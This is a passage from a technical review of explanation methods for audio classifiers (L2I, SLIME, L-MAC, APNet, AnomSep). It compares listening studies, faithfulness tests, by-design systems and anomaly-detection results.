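A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if listeners in general have no preference. Parekh and colleagues tested each difference only in the direction the ratings already showed, which halves the p-value. Chance alone would then produce a p-value below 0.05 in one class out of ten. They found three such values among about seven classes, so some of the preferences are probably real, but only the result for music is convincing by itself. Each class also had only about 20 pairs of ratings, all from the same five or six recordings, and other recordings might have given a different result.

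The way Parekh and colleagues set up SLIME may have affected the comparison. SLIME's developers had demonstrated it on 1.6-second excerpts, but the street recordings last ten seconds. To keep the number of blocks manageable, Parekh and colleagues divided the recordings only in time, into 20 half-second pieces, and allowed at most five in each explanation. A SLIME explanation was therefore at most 2.5 seconds of the original recording, including any traffic noise. If music plays throughout a recording, an L2I explanation can include all of it with the traffic turned down, but a SLIME explanation can include only a quarter of it.

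Parekh and colleagues found that the quality of L2I's explanations for engines, powered saws and machinery impact varied between recordings, because these sounds resemble the background noise. The dictionary probably made this worse, because the noise components used to build it had already captured what engines have in common with traffic. An engine rebuilt from its own components may therefore sound thin, whereas SLIME plays the machine exactly as recorded. This difference could explain why listeners preferred SLIME for machinery impact, but it does not explain why they had no clear preference for engines and saws.

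### A question about the class, not the classifier

Parekh and colleagues used only recordings in which the named class was among the true labels and could be heard. They needed this restriction because listeners can't compare an explanation with a sound that isn't there. But it excluded every false positive, and an owner whose monitor reports an alarm in a silent house needs an explanation more than one who can hear the alarm.

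Listeners also rated how well each explanation matched the class, not how well it showed what the classifier used. If the house monitor relies on barking to report an alarm, a faithful explanation of a recording with both sounds would play the bark. Listeners rating how well it matches an alarm would score it close to 0, and would score a false explanation that played only a clean alarm close to 100.

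The study therefore measured plausibility, as Parekh and colleagues partly acknowledge by testing faithfulness separately. In the 2023 version, they add that they modelled the question on how people judge saliency maps for images, which is by how much the highlighted region overlaps with the object. That practice has the same weakness, because a map can cover a dog perfectly even if the network relied on the grass. Both versions conclude that the study confirms the usefulness of the explanations, although no participant had to use an explanation to complete a task.

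Plausibility still matters, because even a faithful explanation doesn't help people who can't recognise the sound. But ratings would be more informative if listeners also rated sounds from a program that had no access to the classifier. For a recording labelled "dog", this program could compute ordinary NMF activations and play the ten components learned from dog recordings. If listeners rated its output as highly as L2I's, the ratings would reflect the dictionary rather than any information L2I had extracted from the classifier.

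### L-MAC and L2I compared by ear

The study in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* also had 15 participants, who rated explanations for nine recordings on a scale from 0 to 100. They saw the predicted class and answered the same question as in the L2I study, with an added instruction to pay attention to audio quality. Four of the recordings, with L2I's explanations for them, came from the website where Parekh and colleagues present their examples. The other five were random mixtures of two sounds.

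The participants heard explanations from L2I and three versions of L-MAC. Two of the L-MAC versions had an optional second stage of training, meant to improve the sound, and one of those two applied it more selectively. The table gives the average ratings next to the removal scores, which come from a larger set of mixtures.

| Method | Rating, L2I's own examples | Rating, new mixtures | Class survives in explanation alone | Drop after removal |
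|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 59.1 | 64.0 | 81% | 0.39 |
| L-MAC, second stage | 59.8 | 66.7 | 70% | 0.34 |
| L-MAC, selective second stage | 63.7 | 67.2 | 74% | 0.37 |
| L2I | 55.1 | 50.8 | 35% | 0.20 |

L2I comes last both with listeners and on removal scores. It trails by only 4 to 9 points on the examples from its own website, but by 13 to 16 on the new mixtures. Parekh and colleagues presumably picked good examples for their website. The explanations for the new mixtures must come from the other team's adaptation of L2I, which may not work as well as the original.

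L-MAC's second stage raised the listener ratings on both sets of recordings but lowered both removal scores. If the removal scores are right, a developer who chose between versions by listener ratings would choose a less faithful one. However, the ratings differ by only 1 to 5 points, which could be chance with 15 people and nine recordings. The instruction about audio quality also makes the differences harder to interpret, because a listener could give a higher rating for a more pleasant sound. Separate ratings for the match and the quality would have avoided this problem.

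GradCAM, the strongest rival in the removal tests, was not part of the study, so nobody knows how listeners would have rated it.

L-MAC and L2I probably explained different classifiers in the four website examples. L2I explained the network that Parekh and colleagues used, while L-MAC's decoder had learned to explain CNN14. Bolaños and colleagues point out that different models may rely on different parts of a signal, so two faithful explanations of the same recording can differ. The comparison is still fair for a question about the class, but it would make no sense as a comparison of how well the methods explain a classifier.

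*LMAC-TD* (2024) presents a successor to L-MAC that produces its explanations directly as waveforms. Its listening test used nine recordings and a similar question. Listeners preferred two of the new method's three settings to all the other methods tested. The third setting did about as well as the original L-MAC and better than L2I. Paissan and colleagues extended L-MAC to zero-shot classifiers. They support their method with measurements and example spectrograms, and don't describe a listening test.

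### Predicting what the classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output on a new recording. Researchers call this task forward simulation, and in it listeners give answers that are right or wrong, rather than ratings.

*Sparks of Explainability* describes such an experiment with a network that tells huskies from wolves. The 84 participants who passed the screening first saw five pictures, each with the network's decision and an explanation. They then predicted its decisions on seven new pictures without explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a longer version with plots of measurements over time. Participants made 20 predictions, learning after each one whether they were right, and then made 20 more without feedback. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew exactly which moments each decision was based on.

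A study can also measure both how well people predict a model's output and how plausible they find its explanations. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified texts themselves, then saw an explanation and predicted the model's output. They separately rated how understandable, plausible and helpful the explanation was.

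In tests with audio, listeners should not hear an explanation of the recording they are being tested on. L2I's explanations for "alarm" tend to sound like alarms, so a listener could guess the classifier's output from them without understanding anything about how the classifier works. The design with huskies and wolves avoids this problem.

The choice of test recordings matters too. The L2I classifier gets 82.5 per cent of ESC-50 clips right and people get 81.3 per cent right, so both must be right on at least 64 per cent of the clips. A listener who ignored the explanations and just named the sound would therefore predict the classifier's output correctly at least that often.

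The classifier that has learned to recognise alarms by the hum of a refrigerator would make a better test. Listeners could practise on recordings that contain either both sounds or neither, together with the classifier's decisions and L2I's explanations. The decisions alone wouldn't tell them which sound matters. They would then predict the output for four kinds of new recording:

| New recording | Classifier's output | Prediction by someone who thinks it recognises alarms |
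|---|---|---|
| Alarm and hum | Alarm | Alarm |
| Alarm only | No alarm | Alarm |
| Hum only | Alarm | No alarm |
| Neither | No alarm | No alarm |

With equal numbers of each kind, a listener who understood the classifier would be right every time, and one who believed that it recognised alarms would be right half the time. If L2I misled listeners by playing a clean alarm, they would score about 50 per cent, although they might have rated the same explanation near 100 in the earlier studies. A low score could also mean that the explanation contained the hum but the listeners didn't notice it. Measuring how much of the playback is hum would distinguish these cases.

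### Spotting a wrong decision

A more practical question for the owner of the house is whether to believe the monitor this time. To test whether explanations help with this, a researcher could give listeners a mixture of right and wrong decisions and ask them to accept or reject each one. One group would get only the classifier's label and its probability, and another would also hear the explanation. The comparison should include the probability because the classifier already produces it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey that covers studies with other kinds of data, reports that individual explanations did not significantly improve people's performance over showing them the AI's confidence.

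The result would depend on whether listeners also heard the original recording. If they did, they would catch many mistakes by hearing, for example, a baby when the classifier reported a car horn, and the explanation would add little. If they heard only the explanation, it could make them more likely to believe a mistake. When the L2I classifier mistook a baby for a car horn, the explanation did sound like a car horn, so an owner who heard only that sound would have good reason to believe there was a car outside.

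The survey gives some grounds for this worry, since it found that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, including wrong ones. A single accuracy figure can hide this. In an invented example, a classifier is right 82.5 per cent of the time. Listeners accept 80 per cent of its right decisions and 40 per cent of its wrong ones without explanations, and 95 and 70 per cent with them. Their overall accuracy rises from 77 to 84 per cent, even though they accept far more of the classifier's mistakes. A study should therefore report the two acceptance rates separately.

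Asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor substitute for either test. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), 96 people practised with an AI agent and then rated it. One group received no explanations, another received placebic ones, which look like explanations but carry no useful information, and a third received explanations they could act on. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the agent (p = 0.851) or in how much explanatory power they saw in it (p = 0.213). Groups of about 30 are too small to rule out a modest difference, but ratings are weak evidence of usefulness if they don't clearly differ between people who received real explanations and people who received none.

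No preprint from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a prediction test or an error-spotting test with explanations of audio classifiers, although journals in medicine or psychology may contain one. The closest study is *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026), in which participants listened to fake speech recordings while reading explanations of what showed they were fake. They rated 600 explanations, 30 each, which implies 20 participants. They used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate, for example, whether the explanation correctly identified the abnormal part of the sound and whether it was based on something audible. But the researchers had told them beforehand that every recording was fake, so they didn't have to decide whether to believe the detector.

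## Systems that compute the decision from the separated sound

L2I can play the wrong sound because the classifier reaches its decision without using the explanation. A by-design system instead computes its decision from the explanation. How much this guarantees depends on which part of the explanation it uses. The 2023 version of L2I uses the activations of the dictionary, while AnomSep, a detector of unusual sounds, uses the waveform that people hear.

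### Making the interpreter's output the decision

By-design L2I keeps Ψ and Θ from the post-hoc version but uses Θ's class probabilities as its answer, so the house monitor reports an alarm when Θ gives "alarm" the highest probability. The finished system doesn't use the classifier's final layers.

Parekh and colleagues no longer freeze the classifier. They train it together with the interpreter, and for single-label tasks they minimise

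$$\mathcal L = \sum_x \Big[ \underbrace{-\sum_c y_c \log f(x)_c}_{\text{prediction}} + \gamma \cdot \text{imitation} + \alpha \cdot \text{reconstruction} + \beta \cdot \text{sparsity} \Big]$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The prediction term is new. The other three come from the post-hoc version, but they now change the classifier's layers as well as the interpreter. The classifier can therefore become easier to imitate, and its hidden layers can keep details that help to reproduce the spectrogram.

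The prediction term applies to the classifier's output $f(x)$, which the finished system does not use. The interpreter learns from the classifier, which learns from the true labels. Parekh and colleagues also trained a more direct variant that applies the prediction loss to the interpreter's output. Its accuracy on ESC-50 was 64.4 per cent, compared with 70.1 for the original, and it also did worse on the other two datasets.

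They conclude that the hidden layers benefit from a loss on the classifier's own output. A likely reason is that this output doesn't have to pass through the dictionary's activations, so the labels can shape the hidden layers more freely. The interpreter may also learn more from the classifier's probabilities than from the labels. In OpenMIC, only about a tenth of excerpt-instrument pairs have a label, while the classifier gives a probability for every pair. That could be why the variant's score fell most there, from 0.825 to 0.746.

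### What the constraint costs

The table compares the by-design version with the unconstrained classifier and several alternatives. The measures are accuracy for ESC-50, the area under the precision-recall curve for SONYC-UST, and the F1 score for OpenMIC.

| System | ESC-50 | SONYC-UST | OpenMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained classifier | 82.5% | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| FLINT, trained by design | 75.3% | 0.556 | 0.827 |
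| L2I, by design | 70.1% | 0.581 | 0.825 |
| L2I's post-hoc interpreter, used as a classifier | 65.4% | 0.567 | 0.825 |
| L2I, prediction loss on the interpreter | 64.4% | 0.563 | 0.746 |
| APNet | 63.6% | 0.422 | 0.563 |
| NMF, dictionary trained for the task | 46.7% | 0.431 | 0.699 |
| NMF, plain activations | 39.4% | 0.373 | 0.659 |

On ESC-50, the by-design version would make about 600 mistakes in 2,000 clips, compared with 350 for the unconstrained classifier, which would be a serious drawback in a house monitor. It performs only slightly worse than the unconstrained classifier on the street recordings and almost as well on the music. Joint training added nearly five points on ESC-50, where results varied by several points between runs, and nothing on OpenMIC.

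Results differ between the datasets partly because the tasks differ. On ESC-50 the system must choose one of 50 classes, and a slight change in the scores can move the right class into second place, which counts as completely wrong. On the other two datasets, the system judges each of eight sound classes or 20 instruments separately. Even the unconstrained classifier does only moderately well on SONYC-UST, so the constraint may not be the limiting factor there.

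The ESC-50 dictionary also averages only two components per class, compared with ten for SONYC-UST and 15 for OpenMIC. A larger dictionary might help on ESC-50, but probably not much, because the post-hoc interpreter's agreement with the classifier levelled off as the dictionary grew.

FLINT has no dictionary of spectra, yet it also lost seven points on ESC-50. Much of the loss on that dataset may therefore come from computing the decision from a small set of numbers, whatever they represent. The pooling over time could matter too. Parekh and colleagues report the by-design version only with attention pooling, although max pooling had given the post-hoc interpreter much better agreement on ESC-50. They ran no experiment to separate these causes.

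### Comparing a recording with stored examples

*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Automatic Sound Classification* introduced APNet, the audio prototype network. It was the only earlier by-design system for audio that Parekh and colleagues found to compare with their own. An encoder compresses the spectrogram into a table of features, and the network computes the class scores from how similar this table is to learned prototypes. A decoder can turn each prototype back into a spectrogram and then into sound, so the explanation for "alarm" would be a stored alarm that the new recording resembles. *A Model You Can Hear* (2022) also bases audio identification on playable prototypes.

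Each APNet prototype represents a whole clip. In *Toward Interpretable Polyphonic Sound Event Detection with Attention Maps*, Zinemanas, Rocamora and colleagues (2021) explain that this causes trouble when several sounds occur together. A recording with an alarm and a bark would have to lie close to both an alarm prototype and a dog prototype, and they found it hard to train a network to arrange its features that way. This fits the results in the table, where APNet is far ahead of both NMF classifiers on ESC-50, which has one label per clip, but behind the NMF classifier with a trained dictionary on both multi-label datasets.

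The gap between APNet and L2I is harder to interpret. Parekh and colleagues gave APNet as many prototypes as L2I has components, but they acknowledge that network size is also important. APNet's encoder has three convolutional layers, while L2I builds on a much larger network pretrained on AudioSet.

Zinemanas and colleagues replaced the whole-clip prototypes with small patches of sound. Their new network approximates the encoded recording as a sum of patches, each multiplied by a non-negative map of where it occurs. This sum resembles $WH$, with the patches in place of the spectra and the maps in place of the activations. A single linear layer, followed by the sigmoid function, computes the decision from the maps alone.

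On artificial mixtures of city sounds, this network reached an F1 score of 58.8 per cent. Two ordinary networks with three times and 60 times as many parameters scored 57.3 and 58.2. The maps are also more closely tied to the sound than L2I's activations are, because the encoder is shallow. Each value in a map depends on a patch of only 32 frames by 32 mel bands, about a second and a half long and a quarter of the bands high, so a bark in other bands can't affect it. L2I's activations come from deeper layers, where one value can depend on almost the whole frequency range.

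By-design systems can also work on a large scale. *AudioProtoPNet* (2024) describes a prototype network for nearly 10,000 bird species that outperformed Perch, an established bird-sound classifier, on a multi-label benchmark. Perch is a different network, so to measure how much the constraint reduces performance, one would have to compare *AudioProtoPNet* with the same network trained without prototypes.

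### How far the decision depends on the explanation

Parekh and colleagues write that in the by-design version "faithfulness is ensured by-design", and they judge this version mainly by its accuracy. Their claim is correct for the last step, where the score for a class is the sum of the components' contributions and a constant. If the beep contributes 1.2 to the alarm score, removing that contribution lowers the score by exactly 1.2. In the post-hoc version, this was true only of the interpreter's score, which could differ from the classifier's. The by-design version has no separate classifier.

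The claim doesn't extend to the activations, because Ψ still computes them from hidden layers. Suppose that in the training clips beeping and barking always occur together at equal strength. Ψ could then learn to compute the activation of the beep as

$$h_{\text{beep}} = 0.1 \times \text{beeping} + 0.9 \times \text{barking}$$

When both sounds have a strength of 1, the beep's activation is 1. This is the right value for reproducing the spectrogram, so the reconstruction term does not penalise it. If Θ gives the beep a weight of 2 and the bark a weight of 0, the alarm score is 2 for a clip with both sounds, 1.8 for barking alone and 0.2 for beeping alone, so the monitor responds mainly to barking. Yet for a clip with both sounds, the beep component has a relevance of 1, and the owner hears a clean alarm.

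Nothing would seem wrong on recordings like those in the training set, but playing the clip with barking alone would reveal the fault. The monitor would still report an alarm, while the owner would hear at most the faint part of the bark that lies at the beep's frequencies, because the soft mask can only pass on sound that is in the recording.

The decision doesn't depend on the playback either. For ESC-50, the final layer receives 100 pooled numbers, not audio. L2I makes the audio separately by masking the input. If a developer divided the magnitudes instead of their logarithms, or raised the relevance threshold, the owner would hear a different sound but the decision would stay the same. Tests with deleted sounds and planted causes are therefore as necessary for this version as for the post-hoc one.

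A classifier can avoid the problem with the activations by computing them directly from the spectrogram. A bark can then raise the beep's activation only if the bark has energy at the beep's frequencies. In *Acoustic scene classification with matrix factorization for unsupervised feature learning*, Bisot, Serizel and colleagues (2016) learned a dictionary from recordings of places and used the activations as features for recognising the places. They added a supervised form of dictionary learning in *Feature Learning with Matrix Factorization Applied to Acoustic Scene Classification*.

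Parekh and colleagues built the two NMF classifiers in the table this way. The plain one averages the activations over time and passes them to a linear model. The other also adjusts the dictionary to improve classification, which may make its spectra less like real sounds. They tried dictionaries of 64 to 512 components and report the best results. The plain version is 31 points less accurate on ESC-50 than by-design L2I. Most of what makes L2I's activations useful for classification therefore seems to come from the deep layers, which the explanation does not cover.

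### Scoring the sound that a dictionary cannot reproduce

Anomaly detection can tie the decision more closely to the sound, because the system doesn't have to identify what it detects. It learns the normal sounds of a place and reports anything else. In the house, a dictionary learned from ordinary days might cover the refrigerator, the dog and the baby. The system would report an alarm because the spectra in the dictionary can't reproduce it.

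AnomSep models sound as $WH + R$, a dictionary of normal sounds plus a remainder. This model comes from non-negative novelty extraction (NNE), a 2018 method. The energy of the remainder can serve as the anomaly score. The door slam in the earlier example has a remainder of $(0,3,0)$, so its score would be $3^2 = 9$. In *How Can We Detect Anomalous Sounds More Efficiently?* (Kawaguchi, 2019), NNE is one of three methods that extract unusual sounds from noisy factory recordings before a separate module evaluates them.

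Without a restriction, the remainder $R$ could account for the entire recording and leave the dictionary unused. *Robust Non-negative Block Sparse Coding for Acoustic Novelty Detection* (Giri, Krishnaswamy and Helwani, 2019) adds a penalty for every frame in which $R$ is active, so small mismatches between the recording and the dictionary count as ordinary error instead. The system reports an unusual sound when $R$ exceeds four times the typical error in that clip, so the threshold adapts to the background.

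Giri and colleagues mixed gunshots, breaking glass and sirens into recordings of six places, such as a bus and a café. Their method reached an F1 score of 84.8 per cent over ten-second segments. A version without a separate remainder, which used the total error instead, reached 77.3 per cent. They also tested two autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce normal sounds, so that a large error suggests an unusual one. The better autoencoder reached 81.1 per cent. They chose their own method's settings on a tenth of the test data, which may have favoured it slightly.

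### How AnomSep refines the split

Shoda and colleagues object that, with both L2I and L-MAC, a classifier given only the explanation may not repeat its original decision. Security staff who hear the explanation may therefore be unable to judge what that decision was based on. To address this, AnomSep separates the sound first and then computes its decision from the separated sound.

A first pass with NNE gives estimates of $WH$ and $R$. AnomSep uses them to divide the recording with the mask

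$$M_{\text{unusual}} = \frac{R^2}{(WH)^2 + R^2}$$

Squaring the magnitudes gives the stronger part a larger share of each cell. If the normal sound has a magnitude of 3 in a cell and the remainder has a magnitude of 1, the unusual sound gets 10 per cent of the cell instead of 25. The mask divides the magnitudes rather than their logarithms, so the two parts add up to the original recording.

This first split is often poor, especially for voices. In one airport example, NNE assigned a loudspeaker announcement to the unusual sound. AnomSep therefore passes both parts to a generative network that Shoda and colleagues adapted from SAM-Audio, a general sound-separation system. An encoder compresses each part into a code. From training on mixtures of known sounds, the network has learned which way to move the codes to bring them closer to those of the true sounds. It does this in 16 steps, and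 a decoder turns the results into two new waveforms. In the airport example, the announcement faded from the unusual sound and returned to the normal one.

For training, the researchers mixed normal recordings from the site with clips from a large public collection, leaving out clips too similar to the site's normal sounds. A fifth of the examples contained only normal sound, and there the correct unusual sound was silence. The anomaly score is the average energy of the unusual waveform $\tilde a$ over its $T$ samples:

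$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde a(t)^2$$

If $s$ reaches a threshold, AnomSep reports an unusual sound, and staff can listen to exactly the waveform that produced the score.

### Separation and detection results

Shoda and colleagues mixed sirens, breaking glass, gunshots, crying babies and screams into recordings from an airport, a metro station and a public square. They also used unmixed street recordings from SONYC-UST, where alert signals counted as the unusual sounds. Half of the test clips in each set contained no unusual sound, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

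| Method | Airport | Metro station | Public square | New York streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNE, dictionary only | 65% | 63% | 67% | 58% |
| Autoencoder | 85% | 86% | 86% | 67% |
| Distance to normal clips | 90% | 90% | 92% | 57% |
| Adapted SAM-Audio, no dictionary | 89% | 84% | 90% | 66% |
| AnomSep | 89% | 91% | 92% | 69% |

The autoencoder and the distance method (NNE) are end-to-end detectors, which output a score but no sound. NNE converts clips into lists of numbers with a pretrained network and measures how far a new clip lies from the normal ones. AnomSep does about as well as the better of the two on the artificial mixtures and slightly better than both on the street recordings. In these tests, then, it provided an audible explanation without losing accuracy, whereas by-design L2I lost accuracy on ESC-50. AnomSep is slower, however, taking about half a second to process a five-second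 clip, compared with 0.025 seconds for NNE and 0.002 for the autoencoder.

NNE performed poorly, whereas the dictionary method of Giri and colleagues beat autoencoders. That method used 300 spectra and a threshold for each clip. Shoda and colleagues allowed NNE at most 64 spectra, chose the number by separation quality instead of detection performance, and used one fixed threshold per site. Many of their unusual sounds were also quieter than the background. A dictionary alone may therefore be able to exceed 65 per cent.

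How much the dictionary adds to AnomSep is uncertain. Without it, the adapted SAM-Audio was equally accurate at the airport, seven points less accurate at the metro station and two to three points less accurate elsewhere. But small changes in which training clips were used also moved AnomSep's accuracy by several points. In the public square, for example, it was 86 per cent when the researchers left out 5 per cent of the public collection and 92 per cent when they left out 19 per cent.

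They report two measures of separation, both computed without human listeners. The first is a quality score in which higher is better. On the artificial mixtures, the untouched recordings scored 1.4 to 1.5, the unusual sounds separated by NNE 2.2 to 2.6, and those separated by AnomSep 3.9 to 4.0. On the street recordings, NNE scored 2.1 and AnomSep 2.7. Largely the same researchers developed SAM-Audio and the program that computes this score, so the score could be biased towards sounds from a system built on SAM-Audio. The second measure is similarity to the clean original. On the mixtures, AnomSep again scored highest, at 0.70 to 0.73, while NNE scored 0.57 to 0.63, barely above the untouched recordings.

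### What the waveform guarantees

Anyone can recalculate AnomSep's score from the audio file it outputs. A sound can raise the score only by adding energy to that file, so a silent file has a score of zero. Neither version of L2I can be checked this way, because L2I doesn't use the audio it outputs to make its decision.

The score measures only how much sound is in the file, so a leaked announcement with the same energy as a gunshot gets the same score and causes a false alarm. The listener can hear the announcement and dismiss the report, which would be impossible with the score alone. Shoda and colleagues also kept the dictionary, the network and the threshold fixed after training, and they warn that false alarms may increase when the background changes, as it would if the homeowner bought a new refrigerator.

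The guarantee covers only what happens after AnomSep has produced the waveform. The separation step determines whether a sound is unusual, and nobody can read the reason from the refining network's weights. The network could also change the sound, because AnomSep's decoder generates a new waveform and could add sounds that weren't in the recording. A soft mask can only reduce what the microphone recorded. Comparing the sum of AnomSep's normal and unusual waveforms with the recording would reveal large additions.

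Missed events are harder to notice than false alarms. On the New York street recordings, AnomSep's decisions were wrong 31 per cent of the time, counting both missed alert signals and false alarms. If the separation assigns a siren to the normal sound, the score stays low and the unusual waveform is nearly silent. The siren may be clearly audible in the normal waveform, but with a low score nobody has a reason to play it.
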